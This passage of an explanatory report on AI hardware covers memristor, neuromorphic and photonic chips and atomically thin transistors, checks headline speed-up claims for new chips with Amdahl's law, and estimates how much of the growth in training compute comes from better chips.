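The gate spacing is close to the 48 nm of the 2 nm node, and smaller than the 61 nm of the nanotube transistor that its makers compared with 10 nm silicon. But the channels in the matched pair of n-type and p-type transistors were 650 nm wide, about five times the height of a complete logic cell at the 2 nm node. The gate also overlaps the contacts, which slows switching in many nanotube transistors.

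Contact resistance is the main obstacle. Current does not pass easily from metal into such a thin sheet, so earlier transistors had large contacts, which made them too big for dense chips. The new ones have much shorter contacts, and imec and its partners say that performance did not suffer. Reliability also has to improve greatly. If each transistor has an independent 94% chance of working, a circuit of 100 transistors has only about a 1 in 500 chance of having no faulty ones.

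2D materials may first be used in the layers of wiring above finished silicon circuits, where SkyWater's 3D chip has its nanotube transistors. The process is compatible with those layers, and transistors there do not need to outperform the best silicon.

### Arithmetic inside memory cells

An ordinary accelerator reads each weight from memory and sends it to a multiplier. In-memory computing does the multiplication where the weight is stored. The best-known version uses electronic components called memristors. A voltage pulse can change a memristor's resistance, and the new value remains when the power is off. RRAM cells, like those in the nanotube chips from Stanford and SkyWater, are one type of memristor.

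In a memristor array, horizontal wires cross vertical ones, with a memristor at each crossing. Ohm's law says that the current through a component is the voltage multiplied by its conductance, which is one divided by its resistance. If the voltage stands for an input and the conductance stands for a weight, the current is their product. All the currents that enter a vertical wire add up, because electric charge cannot disappear. For a grid with two rows and two columns, the total currents are:

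I₁ = G₁₁V₁ + G₂₁V₂

I₂ = G₁₂V₁ + G₂₂V₂

Here V₁ and V₂ are the voltages on the two rows, and G₂₁, for example, is the conductance where the second row meets the first column. The two currents are the outputs of a layer with two inputs and two neurons.

The systolic array described earlier multiplied the inputs 1 and 2 by the weights 5, 6, 7 and 8. To do the same calculation with memristors, let 0.1 volts stand for an input of 1, and let 10 microsiemens (a unit of conductance) stand for a weight of 1. The rows then receive 0.1 and 0.2 volts, and the currents in microamps are:

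| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row, 0.1 volts | 50 × 0.1 = 5 | 60 × 0.1 = 6 |
| Second row, 0.2 volts | 70 × 0.2 = 14 | 80 × 0.2 = 16 |
| **Total current** | **19** | **22** |

The results, 19 and 22, match those of the systolic array. The grid does all four multiplications and both additions at the same time, and the weights never move. (Since conductance cannot be negative, designers usually represent each weight with two memristors and subtract one current from the other.)

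Analog circuits like this one represent numbers by the size of a current or voltage, so any disturbance to it changes the answer. If both memristors in the first column conducted 3% too much current, the total would be 19.57 microamps, and the circuit would round the result to 20 instead of 19. Such errors come from random noise, small differences between memristors, and the resistance of the wires, which lowers the voltage at distant cells. Random errors partly cancel in a large sum, but errors from wire resistance grow with the size of the grid.

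Drift is a slower change in the stored weights. If the 50-microsiemens memristor falls to 45 over several weeks while the one below it stays the same, the first result drops from 19 to 18.5. Because memristors drift by different percentages, the chip can't correct all the results by multiplying them by the same number. It must rewrite the weights from time to time or give less accurate results.

The third difficulty is converting between digital and analog signals. The rest of the computer is digital, so the array needs a digital-to-analog converter for each input and an analog-to-digital converter for each output, unless several columns share one. Larger grids do much more computation per conversion. A two-by-two grid does four multiply–accumulates for four conversions, while a 256-by-256 grid does 65,536 for 512 conversions, or 128 for each one.

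But a large grid needs more precise converters. With 4-bit inputs and 4-bit weights, each product can reach 15 × 15 = 225, and a sum of 256 products can reach 57,600. A converter needs 16 bits to distinguish all the possible sums. Each extra bit roughly doubles the energy of a conversion, and at high precision the increase can be closer to fourfold. Designers therefore often use converters with fewer bits and accept some rounding.

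Language models cause further problems. With two memristors for each weight, a model with 70 billion weights would fill about two million 256-by-256 grids. The chip would also have to handle the key–value cache, which changes with every token. Memristors suit numbers that stay the same, because writing to them is slower than writing to SRAM and gradually wears them out. The chip would therefore need digital circuits and ordinary memory for the cache.

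Several research groups have built chips with working memristor arrays. Commercial factories can also make memristor cells for storing bits, as SkyWater's RRAM shows. Analog arithmetic is harder because each cell must hold one of many finely graded resistances without drifting, while storing a bit takes only two clearly different ones.

### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the way nerve cells communicate. Their artificial neurons exchange brief pulses of equal size, called spikes. Each neuron keeps a running total, called its potential, which rises when spikes arrive and leaks away in between. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out a spike and resets.

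Suppose a neuron fires when its potential reaches a threshold of 4. It loses half its potential in each time step, and each incoming spike adds 3, the weight of its connection. If spikes arrive in steps one and two, the potential goes to 3, then to 1.5 + 3 = 4.5, and the neuron fires. If they arrive in steps one and three, the potential goes to 3, then 1.5, then 0.75 + 3 = 3.75, and the neuron doesn't fire. Because the effect of the spikes depends on their timing, networks of such neurons can suit data that changes over time, such as sound or movement.

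The hardware can be event-driven, meaning it computes only when a spike arrives. A spike is either present or absent, so the chip adds the weight to the potential without multiplying. If only 5% of the neurons fire in a time step, the chip can skip 95% of the additions. A GPU normally does every multiplication in a matrix, even when many of the inputs are zero.

Neuromorphic chips can simulate many neurons while using little power. IBM's TrueNorth simulates a million neurons and 256 million connections on 65 milliwatts, according to *SNAP-V* (Gunawardana, Peeris and colleagues, 2026). Intel's Loihi has 131,072 neurons, and Loihi 2 can fit up to eight times as many in each core. SpiNNaker, a system of many chips built around ordinary processor cores, supports up to a billion neurons. A language model with 70 billion weights has about 270 times as many connections as TrueNorth.

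Most of the applications that Gunawardana and colleagues list are much smaller. A 34-neuron network keeps a simulated or robotic car in its lane, and a 22-neuron network controls an insect-like walking robot. The walking network ran on SpiNNaker and used almost none of that system's capacity.

Gunawardana and colleagues designed a small chip that combines a neuromorphic accelerator with ordinary RISC-V processor cores. The accuracy of the networks they tested differed by an average of 2.62% between the hardware design and ordinary software. They checked the chip's digital description before manufacture and estimated that it would use 1.05 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per synaptic operation, which is the handling of one spike at one connection.

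That works out at about 0.95 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Each one replaces a multiply–accumulate, and an H100 does about 0.7 trillion of those per joule at its rated 16-bit speed. Nvidia's figures for a data centre full of Rubin GPUs imply about 3.5 trillion per joule with 8-bit numbers. The small chip does well for the assumed 45 nm process, but its operations don't use dramatically less energy than a GPU's, so its savings have to come from doing fewer of them.

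Whether a neuromorphic chip does fewer operations than an ordinary one depends on how the network represents numbers. In rate coding, a larger number means more spikes in a given period, so an accurate value can take many time steps. If 5% of the neurons fire in each step but the network needs 20 steps to reach an answer, the chip does as many additions as an ordinary network does multiply–accumulates. Other schemes represent a number by the exact time of a single spike, which takes fewer spikes but requires more precise timing. Memory, which also uses energy to store the weights, accounts for most of the power that large neuromorphic systems use.

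Training is the biggest obstacle to using these chips for mainstream AI. To train an ordinary network, a computer works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the final error. Spikes make this difficult because a tiny change usually has no effect. In the example with spikes in steps one and three, raising the weight from 3 to 3.1 lifts the final potential from 3.75 to 3.875, but the neuron still does not fire. It fires only when the weight reaches 3.2. Because the output is the same at 3 and 3.1, it doesn't show the training algorithm which way to adjust the weight.

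Researchers commonly get around this in two ways. They can replace the sudden jump with a smooth curve during training, which is called using surrogate gradients. The computer must then keep track of the network through all its time steps, which takes extra memory and time. Or they can train an ordinary network and convert it into a spiking one, which often needs many time steps to match the original's accuracy. Either way, the training usually happens on conventional hardware. One small neuromorphic system that Gunawardana and colleagues describe needs a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, for training.

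### Photonic processors

Photonic processors multiply using light. In the simplest method, called modulation, a chip represents an input by the brightness of a beam and a weight by the fraction of that light a device lets through. If the brightness is 0.8 and the device passes half the light, the result is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A light detector can add several results by collecting the light from all the beams. If a second beam has a brightness of 0.6 and a weight of 0.25, the detector receives 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55.

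Other designs use interference. A Mach–Zehnder interferometer splits a beam of light in two, delays one half and recombines the two halves. If the peaks of the two waves arrive together, the waves reinforce each other, and if the peaks of one meet the troughs of the other, they cancel. With a delay of a third of a wavelength, the wave that leaves through one of the exits is half as high as the wave that entered, so the device has multiplied the input by 0.5. A network of interferometers can multiply a set of inputs by a matrix as light passes through. Light of different colours can also share a path, which lets one device work on several inputs at once.

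The multiplication takes very little time and energy, but the numbers start and finish in electronic memory. So for each calculation, the chip has to turn digital inputs into analog signals and then into light, detect the light that comes out, and turn the result back into digital form. As with memristors, a larger matrix needs fewer conversions per multiplication.

Photonic chips also need more light for more precise calculations. Light consists of individual photons, so the measured brightness of a beam varies slightly at random. Each extra bit of precision requires halving this variation relative to the signal, which takes four times as much light. The industry's move towards shorter numbers, some with only four bits, therefore helps photonic chips.

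*A New Kind of Computer* (2025), by the American company Lightmatter, describes the most complete demonstration of a photonic chip so far. The processor ran ResNet, which recognises images, BERT, which is a language model, and a DeepMind learning algorithm that plays Atari video games. It also divided images into regions by content. Its accuracy approached that of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the company did not have to retrain the networks to suit the chip. Lightmatter says earlier photonic chips had been shown only on simplified tests.

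These are real networks, but small by current standards. The larger version of BERT has about 340 million weights, so a model with 70 billion is about 200 times as large.

Lightmatter's photonic processor does 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light, or about 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W). The H100, on sale since 2022, is rated at about 1.4 TOPS/W and is 15 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, although it uses a different number format. Lightmatter made photonic arithmetic accurate enough for standard neural networks but did not show that it was more efficient than the best electronics.

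This is partly because the package's six chips contain a million photonic components and 50 billion transistors, or 50,000 transistors per photonic component. Electronics still has to control the light, convert the signals, and store the data.

Lightmatter's current priority is using light to carry data between chips, and it sells a product for this called Passage. A foreword to its announcement describes the photonic processor as a look ahead and says that the problem to solve today is "interconnecting millions of chips".

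Linking chips with light is much easier than computing with it. A link has to carry only ones and zeros, so small changes in brightness don't corrupt the data. The data has to leave the chip in any case, and over longer distances light loses less energy than an electrical signal in a wire. Large AI systems also need a lot of communication between chips, because developers split models across many of them.

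Manufacturers are already bringing optical links closer to the processor. TSMC planned to start production in 2026 of links that sit inside the chip's package. It says they are twice as power-efficient as links that plug into the circuit board and have a tenth of the delay. These figures are for moving data and don't measure the efficiency of arithmetic done with light.

Lightmatter also argues that nanotube processors could be at most about twice as efficient as silicon ones, because roughly half of a chip's energy goes into charging its wires. That limit holds only if the wires use as much energy as they do in silicon chips. The nanotube projections are based on a lower supply voltage, which would also save energy in the wires, so a larger gain is possible in principle.

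### How close each technology is to use

In the table, a laboratory device is a transistor or small test circuit, and a working prototype can run a complete program or neural network. A foundry process means a commercial factory can make the technology on its production line. A technology's stage does not predict whether it will succeed. For example, stacked silicon is at an earlier stage than photonic processors, but large chipmakers are already developing it as the successor to their current transistors.

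| Technology | Furthest stage reached | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nm silicon | Product in use | TSMC mass-produces it |
| Optical links between chips | Product in use | Plug-in versions are on sale; versions inside the package were due to enter production in 2026 |
| Nanotube transistors above silicon | Foundry process | SkyWater has made a 3D prototype, but nobody sells one as a product |
| Photonic processors | Working prototype | Lightmatter's processor ran ResNet and BERT |
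| Neuromorphic chips | Working prototype | Researchers use Loihi, TrueNorth and SpiNNaker for small networks |
| Memristor arrays for analog arithmetic | Working prototype | Research chips run small neural networks |
| Stacked silicon | Laboratory device | IBM has tested inverters, and imec and Samsung have made transistors |
| Atomically thin materials | Laboratory device | imec, ASML and TSMC have made transistors on 300 mm wafers |

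## How should claims of huge speed-ups be read?

News reports about new kinds of chip often include very large numerical claims. In 2024, Live Science reported that Peking University's nanotube processor was "1,700 times more efficient" than Google's Edge TPU, a small chip that runs neural networks in cameras and other devices. Live Science later removed the comparison, citing a calculation error in an editor's note but not explaining it.

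### What probably went wrong

The numbers in the original article suggest the following explanation, which is a reconstruction.

1. The article gave the nanotube chip's power as 295 microwatts and its efficiency as a trillion operations per watt.
2. Someone apparently took the trillion operations for a speed and divided it by 295 microwatts. This gives about 3,390 TOPS/W.
3. The Edge TPU does 4 trillion operations per second on 2 watts, or 2 TOPS/W.
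4. Dividing 3,390 by 2 gives 1,695, which matches the article's "nearly 1,700".

The efficiency figure was already per watt, so this calculation divides by power twice. It also combines the power of the chip Si and colleagues built with the efficiency of the one they only simulated. A quick check would have exposed the mistake. The real chip has nine multiply–accumulate cells, so it can do at most 18 operations per cycle. To do a trillion operations per second, it would need a clock of about 56 gigahertz, but even the simulated version ran at 0.85 gigahertz.

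In a like-for-like comparison using 8-bit numbers, the simulated nanotube chip achieves 1 TOPS/W and Google's Edge TPU achieves 2. But the simulation assumed the 180 nm node, which silicon chips reached about twenty years before the Edge TPU went on sale. Half the efficiency on such an old process might be a good result for nanotubes, if a real chip could match the simulation.

### Five tests

Five questions would have caught this error, and they are useful for other claims too.

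- What was the new chip compared with? A GPU has to run many kinds of program, so a chip designed for a single task ought to beat it at that task. Another specialised chip is a tougher rival. To find out what a new material or component contributes, the best comparison is the same design without it.
- At what numerical precision? Multiplying two 8-bit numbers means combining 64 pairs of bits, but multiplying two 2-bit numbers means combining only four. TOPS figures count each multiplication as one operation, although the shorter one takes roughly a sixteenth of the work.
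- On what task? A memory chip from the University of Hong Kong is about 100 million times as fast as a standard CPU, according to ScienceNet.cn's *港大研制出全新极简架构芯片 处理速度较标准CPU快1亿倍* (2026). The task was to calculate Hamming distances, which means counting the positions where two strings of bits differ. The chip compares its input with every stored string at once, while a CPU works through them in turn. Most programs spend little of their time on this.
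- Does the figure cover the chip or the whole system? Loading data, converting signals and reading out the answer all take time and energy.
- Did anyone measure it? Some figures come from a working chip and others from a simulation of a better one. Many combine the two.

### Amdahl's law

A formula called Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, shows how much a faster part speeds up a whole system. If one part takes up a share p of the original running time, and a new chip makes that part s times as fast, then:

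overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds and spends 60 of them on multiplication. A new chip does the multiplications 100 times as fast, in 0.6 seconds. The other 40 seconds remain, so the program now takes 40.6 seconds and runs about 2.5 times as fast. Making the multiplications even faster could save at most another 0.6 seconds.

| Share of the original time that the chip speeds up | Overall gain if that part is 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
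|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

The same formula works for energy if p is the share of energy instead of time. It can also be solved for p. To make a whole task 478 times as fast, a chip must speed up parts that originally took at least 99.8% of the time.

### A memristor chip 478 times as fast as a GPU

In July, Chik (2026) reported a speed-up of up to 478 times over an Nvidia GPU for a chip from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (*Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*). The chip works out the shape of the brain's folded surface from an MRI scan. A small neural network calculates how each part of a digital surface should move, the chip moves it a short step, and the process repeats until the surface fits the scan. Shorter steps are more accurate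 but take longer, so the program keeps adjusting the step length.

Conventional hardware finds the right step length by trial and error. The new chip uses the drift of its memristors, which is normally a source of errors. The researchers control this drift so that the conductance represents the step length.

In *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), the researchers give a range of 50 to 478 times the speed of Nvidia's A100 GPU. The figure seems to depend on how much error the program accepts. Maier (2026), in *Turning a Flaw into Feature*, gives these times for a full reconstruction:

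| | A100 | Memristor chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | 21 seconds | 0.426 seconds | 49 |
| Fastest | 1.8 seconds | 0.0038 seconds | 474 |

The chip's slowest time is for an error tolerance of 10⁻⁷, and its fastest is for a tolerance of 10⁻¹, a million times looser. The ratios nearly match the published range. If the GPU's times are for the same two settings, the 478-fold gain applies to the loosest tolerance, and the gain at the tightest is about 50-fold.

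News reports made these settings easy to confuse. Chik gave the range of 50 to 478 alongside a time of less than half a second, which fits only the slow, accurate setting. The website Live in the Future then multiplied half a second by 478 and concluded that the A100 takes about four minutes, more than eleven times the longest time Maier gave for it. In *A Chip Smaller Than a Grain of Rice Reconstructs the Brain*, it combined this figure with a guess for the chip's power and calculated that the chip uses about a million times less energy. Like the 1,700-fold claim, this calculation combined incompatible numbers.

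The size of a speed-up also depends heavily on which chip is used for comparison. The A100 dates from 2020, and Nvidia has released three newer generations since. Compared with other chips designed for this kind of calculation, the memristor chip is 3.8 to 36 times as fast and uses 12 to 25 times less power. Neuroscience News' *New Chip Matches Real-Time Human Brain Speed* lists the second range as a saving in energy, which is a different quantity. A chip that is four times as fast on a twelfth of the power uses a forty-eighth of the energy for each task.

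Low precision and small scale limit how far the result applies to AI in general. Each memristor holds one of 16 levels, and the largest weight matrix has 128 rows and 128 columns, or about 16,000 weights. The speed-up over the A100 also comes from a mixture of hardware measurements and simulations, not a direct comparison of two finished machines.

Peking University's own headline went further. The "speed" in *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) is the time the chip takes for one round of its calculation, 2.12 milliseconds. The researchers had aimed for less than 10 milliseconds so that the chip could keep up with activity in the brain. A full reconstruction at the strictest tolerance takes about as long as 200 such rounds. The chip models the brain's shape, and its speed has no bearing on how quickly a machine could think.

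Amdahl's law also applies outside the computer. If an MRI scan takes five minutes and the GPU then takes 21 seconds, the whole process takes 321 seconds. With the memristor chip it would take just over 300 seconds, about 7% less. The time saved would matter more during an operation, when a surgeon needs images that keep up with a moving brain.

### Max-Cut in a microsecond

In December 2026, researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Zhejiang University reported a memristor chip for Max-Cut, a puzzle in which the points of a network must be divided into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. If four points form a square, putting the two left-hand points in one group leaves two links running between the groups, but putting opposite corners together leaves all four. A network of 96 points has about 4 × 10^28 possible divisions, far too many to check one by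 one.

The chip represents each point by an electrical state and each link by the conductance of memristors. The states influence one another until they settle, and the final pattern is the chip's answer. The circuit can settle on a division that is better than all similar ones but not the best overall, so the researchers gradually change its behaviour during the run to help it find a better one.

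GeekRadar's *A 96-variable chip tackles a network puzzle by letting its voltages settle* (2026) describes a physical chip that solved puzzles with 96 points. The fastest result, at most one microsecond and 69.9 nanojoules, came from a simulation of a circuit for 800 points.

The simulated circuit would be much harder to build. Linking every pair of 96 points takes 4,560 links, while linking every pair of 800 points takes 319,600, about 70 times as many. Errors from wire resistance also grow with the size of the grid, so the simulated result needs to be confirmed on a real chip of that size.

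The microsecond also covers only the time the circuit takes to reach a target score on a benchmark, not the time needed to load the puzzle and read the answer. If the chip had to set all 319,600 links one after another, at 100 nanoseconds each, loading would take 32 milliseconds, or 32,000 times as long as solving. Making the circuit settle faster would then save a user almost no time. The loading time would matter less to someone who ran the same puzzle many times.

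Even a complete success would not make language models faster, because Max-Cut is a different kind of problem from running a neural network. *Continuous-time memristor crossbar system with quantum-inspired annealing for one-step combinatorial optimization* (Li, 2025) lists logistics, chemistry and economics as fields with problems of the same general type as Max-Cut.

### The hundredfold gain from optical links

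Also in July, the article *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) described a Peking University system that uses light to carry data between ordinary electronic chips. The chips still do all the arithmetic electronically.

In *On-chip large-scale all-optical interconnect...*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a five-layer neural network that removes noise from images. They put each layer on its own FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, and joined the chips with optical links that carry 400 gigabits per second. As soon as one chip finishes an image, it passes the result to the next chip and starts on another image. The data therefore does not have to return to shared memory after every layer.

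The optical system's five FPGAs processed 1,000 images in 105 microseconds. A GPU took 15.6 milliseconds for the same work, according to Electronics For You's *Optical Chip Link Accelerates AI Inference*, so the optical system was nearly 150 times as fast. This speed-up was measured on a complete working system, which makes it stronger evidence than the simulated Max-Cut figure.

However, the GPU spent almost all its time on something other than arithmetic. The five FPGAs have a combined speed of 1.969 trillion operations per second, so they can have done at most about 207 million operations in 105 microseconds. The GPU is rated at 16.96 trillion operations per second and could do that many in about 12 microseconds. It took 15.6 milliseconds, so it ran at less than 0.1% of its rated speed.

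GPUs perform best when they get a large amount of work at once, and each image here has only 32,768 bits, about 4 kilobytes. The 150-fold gain would therefore probably shrink on a bigger network or with bigger batches of images. Large language models would also be too big for this approach, because their weights would not fit in the FPGAs' on-chip memory, where the small network's weights are stored.

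The other number in the reports, one-ninth of the computing resources, is the ratio of the two rated speeds, 1.969 to 16.96. It does not mean that the optical system needed a ninth of the hardware, money or electricity. The system used five processors and a switch chip, and was compared with a single GPU.

The comparison with a GPU also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the optical links, because spreading the layers over five FPGAs would help with any fast link. Running the same five FPGAs with electrical links would separate the two effects.

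### The case for narrow gains and small prototypes

Engineers have good reasons to design chips for a single task. Google's first TPU could only run trained neural networks, but Google had so much of that work that the roughly 14-fold gain in speed was valuable. A chip for modelling the brain's surface has a much smaller market, but it could still be useful. Yang Yuchao, who led the team, told the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily that it could help with surgical navigation and early screening for Alzheimer's disease.

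The optical system also worked as intended. Sending 1,000 of those images over a single 400-gigabit link takes 82 microseconds, so the system's total of 105 microseconds is not far above the minimum. Tao and colleagues argue that designing the algorithm, chips and links together can achieve particular goals with limited computing power. Their result supports this for applications that need a fast response, such as a device that must react to its surroundings.

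It is reasonable for a prototype to be small, because a small chip lets researchers test one uncertain idea before they spend money on a large one. In the Hong Kong group's 2023 system, the memristors did part of the calculation and an ordinary computer updated the state of each point, so signals had to pass back and forth in every round. In the 2026 chip, the analog circuit does the updating itself. The researchers could test this change on real hardware with 96 points, and they needed only a 180 nm process for the circuits underneath the memristors.

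An older manufacturing process can also make a new design look worse than it is. The brain-surface chip uses a 40 nm process, while the A100 uses a 7 nm one. Some of the memristor chip's advantage might grow on a newer process, although analog circuits gain less than digital ones from smaller transistors.

A narrow gain can also have wider uses. The Hong Kong memory chip needs two transistors per cell instead of the usual 16. Li Can, whose group designed it, regards attention as a kind of search, in which a language model finds the earlier words that matter for the next one. The group is studying whether similar hardware could do this for large models. Packaging problems must still be solved before the chip can be mass-produced.

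For the Max-Cut chip, GeekRadar proposes timing the whole job next, from loading a fresh puzzle to reading out a usable answer.

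## How much of the growth in AI computing comes from better chips?

The chips that AI developers buy in large numbers improve much more slowly than a reader might expect from headlines about prototypes. Since 2023, their performance per dollar has risen by about 50% a year. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so gains in performance per dollar can explain only part of that growth.

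### How fast training compute is growing

The report by Bengio and colleagues and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) both give the rate of fivefold growth a year. At this rate, training compute doubles every 5.2 months. The trend in training compute for leading language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020.

Epoch AI's 90% confidence range for annual growth is four to six times. The largest training run in its published estimates, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Companies reveal little about their newest models, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models is limited after early 2025, so the current growth rate is less certain than the long-term trend.

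When growth is this fast, forecasts depend heavily on the starting date. Bengio and colleagues write in one place that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 and in another that it would grow about 3,000-fold if the trend continued. These figures match three and five years of fivefold annual growth (5³ = 125 and 5⁵ = 3,125).

### Two ways to split the growth

Training compute equals the number of chips multiplied by the rated speed of each chip, the length of the training run and the share of the rated speed that developers use. It also equals spending multiplied by the number of operations that each dollar buys.

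The two methods divide up the same operations differently, so shares from one should not be added to shares from the other. If a developer rents the same chips for twice as long, the increase counts as a longer run under the hardware method and as higher spending under the money method. A chip that is twice as fast and costs twice as much counts as an improvement only under the hardware method.

These are Epoch AI's latest rates:

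| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5 times | since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5 times | current trend |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49 times | 2023–2025 |
| Number of chips in a training run | 1.69 times | since 2018 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | since 2018 |
| Length of a training run | 1.4 times | since 2020 |
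| Share of the chips' speed in use | about 1.1 times | since 2018 |

The money figures fit together well, since 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2, but the four hardware figures multiply to only 3.7. Most of the hardware figures cover periods that start earlier, when total growth was about 4.2 times a year. Epoch AI also estimated each one from a different set of models, because many developers publish only some of the details. The figure for the share of speed in use comes from just 22 models.

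If training compute now grows fivefold a year and the other hardware growth rates have not changed, the number of chips must be growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year instead of 1.69.

### Why the shares use logarithms

Suppose performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, as it did over the longer term, and training compute grows by a factor of 5. Everything else combined must then grow by a factor of 5 / 1.3 = 3.85. These increases of 30% and 285% add up to 315%, but training compute grows by 400%. The other 85 percentage points come from multiplying the two factors, and there is no obvious way to assign them to one or the other.

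Counting doublings solves this problem, because the doublings of two factors add up when the factors multiply. Fivefold growth is 2.32 doublings. A factor of 1.3 is 0.38 doublings, and 3.85 is the other 1.94. Better value therefore accounts for 0.38 / 2.32, or about 16% of the growth. Logarithms count doublings, and any base gives the same share:

ln 1.3 / ln 5 = 0.262 / 1.609 = 16%

With the latest rate of 1.49, the share rises to ln 1.49 / ln 5, or about 25%. Both rates are uncertain, and using the ends of their 90% ranges gives shares from 17% to 37%.

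Even if better chips account for only a quarter of the growth, their effect adds up to a lot over time. If chips provide 1.49 times as much computing per dollar each year, the same budget buys about seven times as much after five years. But this calculation does not show what would have happened without better chips. Developers might have spent less if computing had stayed expensive, or more to make up for it.

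Other comparisons give different shares:

| What is growing | Growth per year | Part from better chips | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs, with the long-term rate for value | 5 times | 1.3 times per dollar | 16% |
| Largest training runs, with the latest rate for value | 5 times | 1.49 times per dollar | 25% |
| Largest training runs since 2018, by hardware | 3.6 times | 1.41 times per chip | 27% |
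| OpenAI's computing power, 2023–2025 | 4 times | 1.3 times per watt | 21% |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5 times | 1.3 times per dollar | 31% |
| All AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 1.49 times per dollar | 44% |

The third row multiplies the separate trends for chip speed, chip numbers and run length, using an older figure of 1.53 for run length. For the supercomputers, Epoch AI found that performance doubled every nine months and the cost of buying the hardware doubled every 13 months.

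OpenAI's row uses electricity instead of money. The company's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Epoch AI estimates that their computing power grew about fourfold each year. It based this estimate on the electricity figures and assumptions about which Nvidia chips OpenAI used, so the row is a rough check and not a separate measurement.

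Better chips account for the largest share of growth in the last row because spending on all AI chips has grown more slowly than spending on the largest training runs. If the total computing power sold grows 2.5 times a year and computing power per dollar grows 1.49 times, spending must grow about 1.7 times. That matches the 70% annual growth in capital spending by the largest cloud companies.

### Testing the price-performance figure

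To get the 1.49 rate, Epoch AI divided the total rated performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. This ratio measures what the average dollar bought, which can differ a lot from what the best chip on sale offered. The data cover 24 kinds of chip.

Value improved by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. With training compute growing fivefold a year throughout, better value would account for 4% of the growth in the first period and 43% in the second.

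The two rates also cover different periods and kinds of AI work. The rate for value covers chips sold from 2023 to 2025 for any AI work, including running models. The rate for training compute starts in 2020 and covers only the largest language models, which may use chips bought a year or more earlier. The data also leave out any improvement from Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, because Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter, according to Epoch AI.

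Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the bit length of the number format. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so it scores the same either way. This stops a chip from looking better just because its maker quotes a speed for shorter numbers.

The adjustment assumes that halving the number of bits doubles the speed. On Rubin, going from 16 bits to 8 makes the chip more than four times as fast, so its score depends on the format. A developer who needs 16-bit numbers gains much less from the new chip, as Nvidia's specifications show:

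| | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | 1.98 | 17.5 | 8.8 times |
| 16-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | 0.99 | 4 | 4.0 times |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 19.2 | 5.7 times |
| Links to other GPUs (TB/s) | 0.9 | 3 | 3.3 times |

The price-performance figure covers only arithmetic, not memory or networking. A training run that spends much of its time exchanging data between GPUs would benefit less from Rubin than the 8-bit speed suggests.

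Counting only arithmetic can also understate progress in running models. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index accounts for memory and communication between chips (Epoch AI's *AI chips*). By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*).

The rate uses the price of the accelerator alone, but buyers also pay for servers, network equipment, buildings and electricity. An earlier series from Epoch AI divided the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight, so its price per GPU includes a share of the server and of the links between its chips.

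Prices also include the chip designer's profit. According to Epoch AI's sales data, buyers spent about $155 billion or more on Nvidia's chips in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that the components of all the chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon that year cost roughly $53 billion. Even if all those components had gone into Nvidia's chips, they would have made up only about a third of what buyers paid. The rest covered Nvidia's research and other costs as well as its profit.

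A change in Nvidia's profit margin would change price-performance even if the hardware stayed the same. If the company cut its prices by 20%, a dollar would buy 25% more computing. In Epoch AI's comparison, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, a recent Blackwell chip. The comparison favours Google because it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU but what customers pay for the GB300.

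Many developers rent chips instead of buying them, and rental prices can rise. By May 2026, high demand had raised the hourly price of renting a GPU by about 30% that year, so a dollar spent renting the same GPU bought about 23% less computing.

### Where the improvement in chips came from

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) lists better chip designs, denser transistors and number formats with fewer bits as the three main sources of recent progress. It does not include a figure for each one's contribution, but Nvidia's specifications for two of its leading GPUs, the P100 (2016) and the H100 (2022), allow a rough calculation.

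The P100 does 21.2 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. The H100 does 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, about 93 times as many. Over the same six years, the number of transistors rose from 15.3 to 80 billion, the area of the silicon from 610 to 814 square millimetres, and the clock speed from 1.48 to 1.83 gigahertz. Using logarithms again, the gain splits up as follows:

| Source | Factor | Share |
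|---|---|---|
| More arithmetic per transistor in each cycle, largely from matrix units | 7.2 | 44% |
| Denser transistors | 3.9 | 30% |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 2.0 | 15% |
| A larger piece of silicon | 1.3 | 6% |
| A faster clock | 1.2 | 5% |

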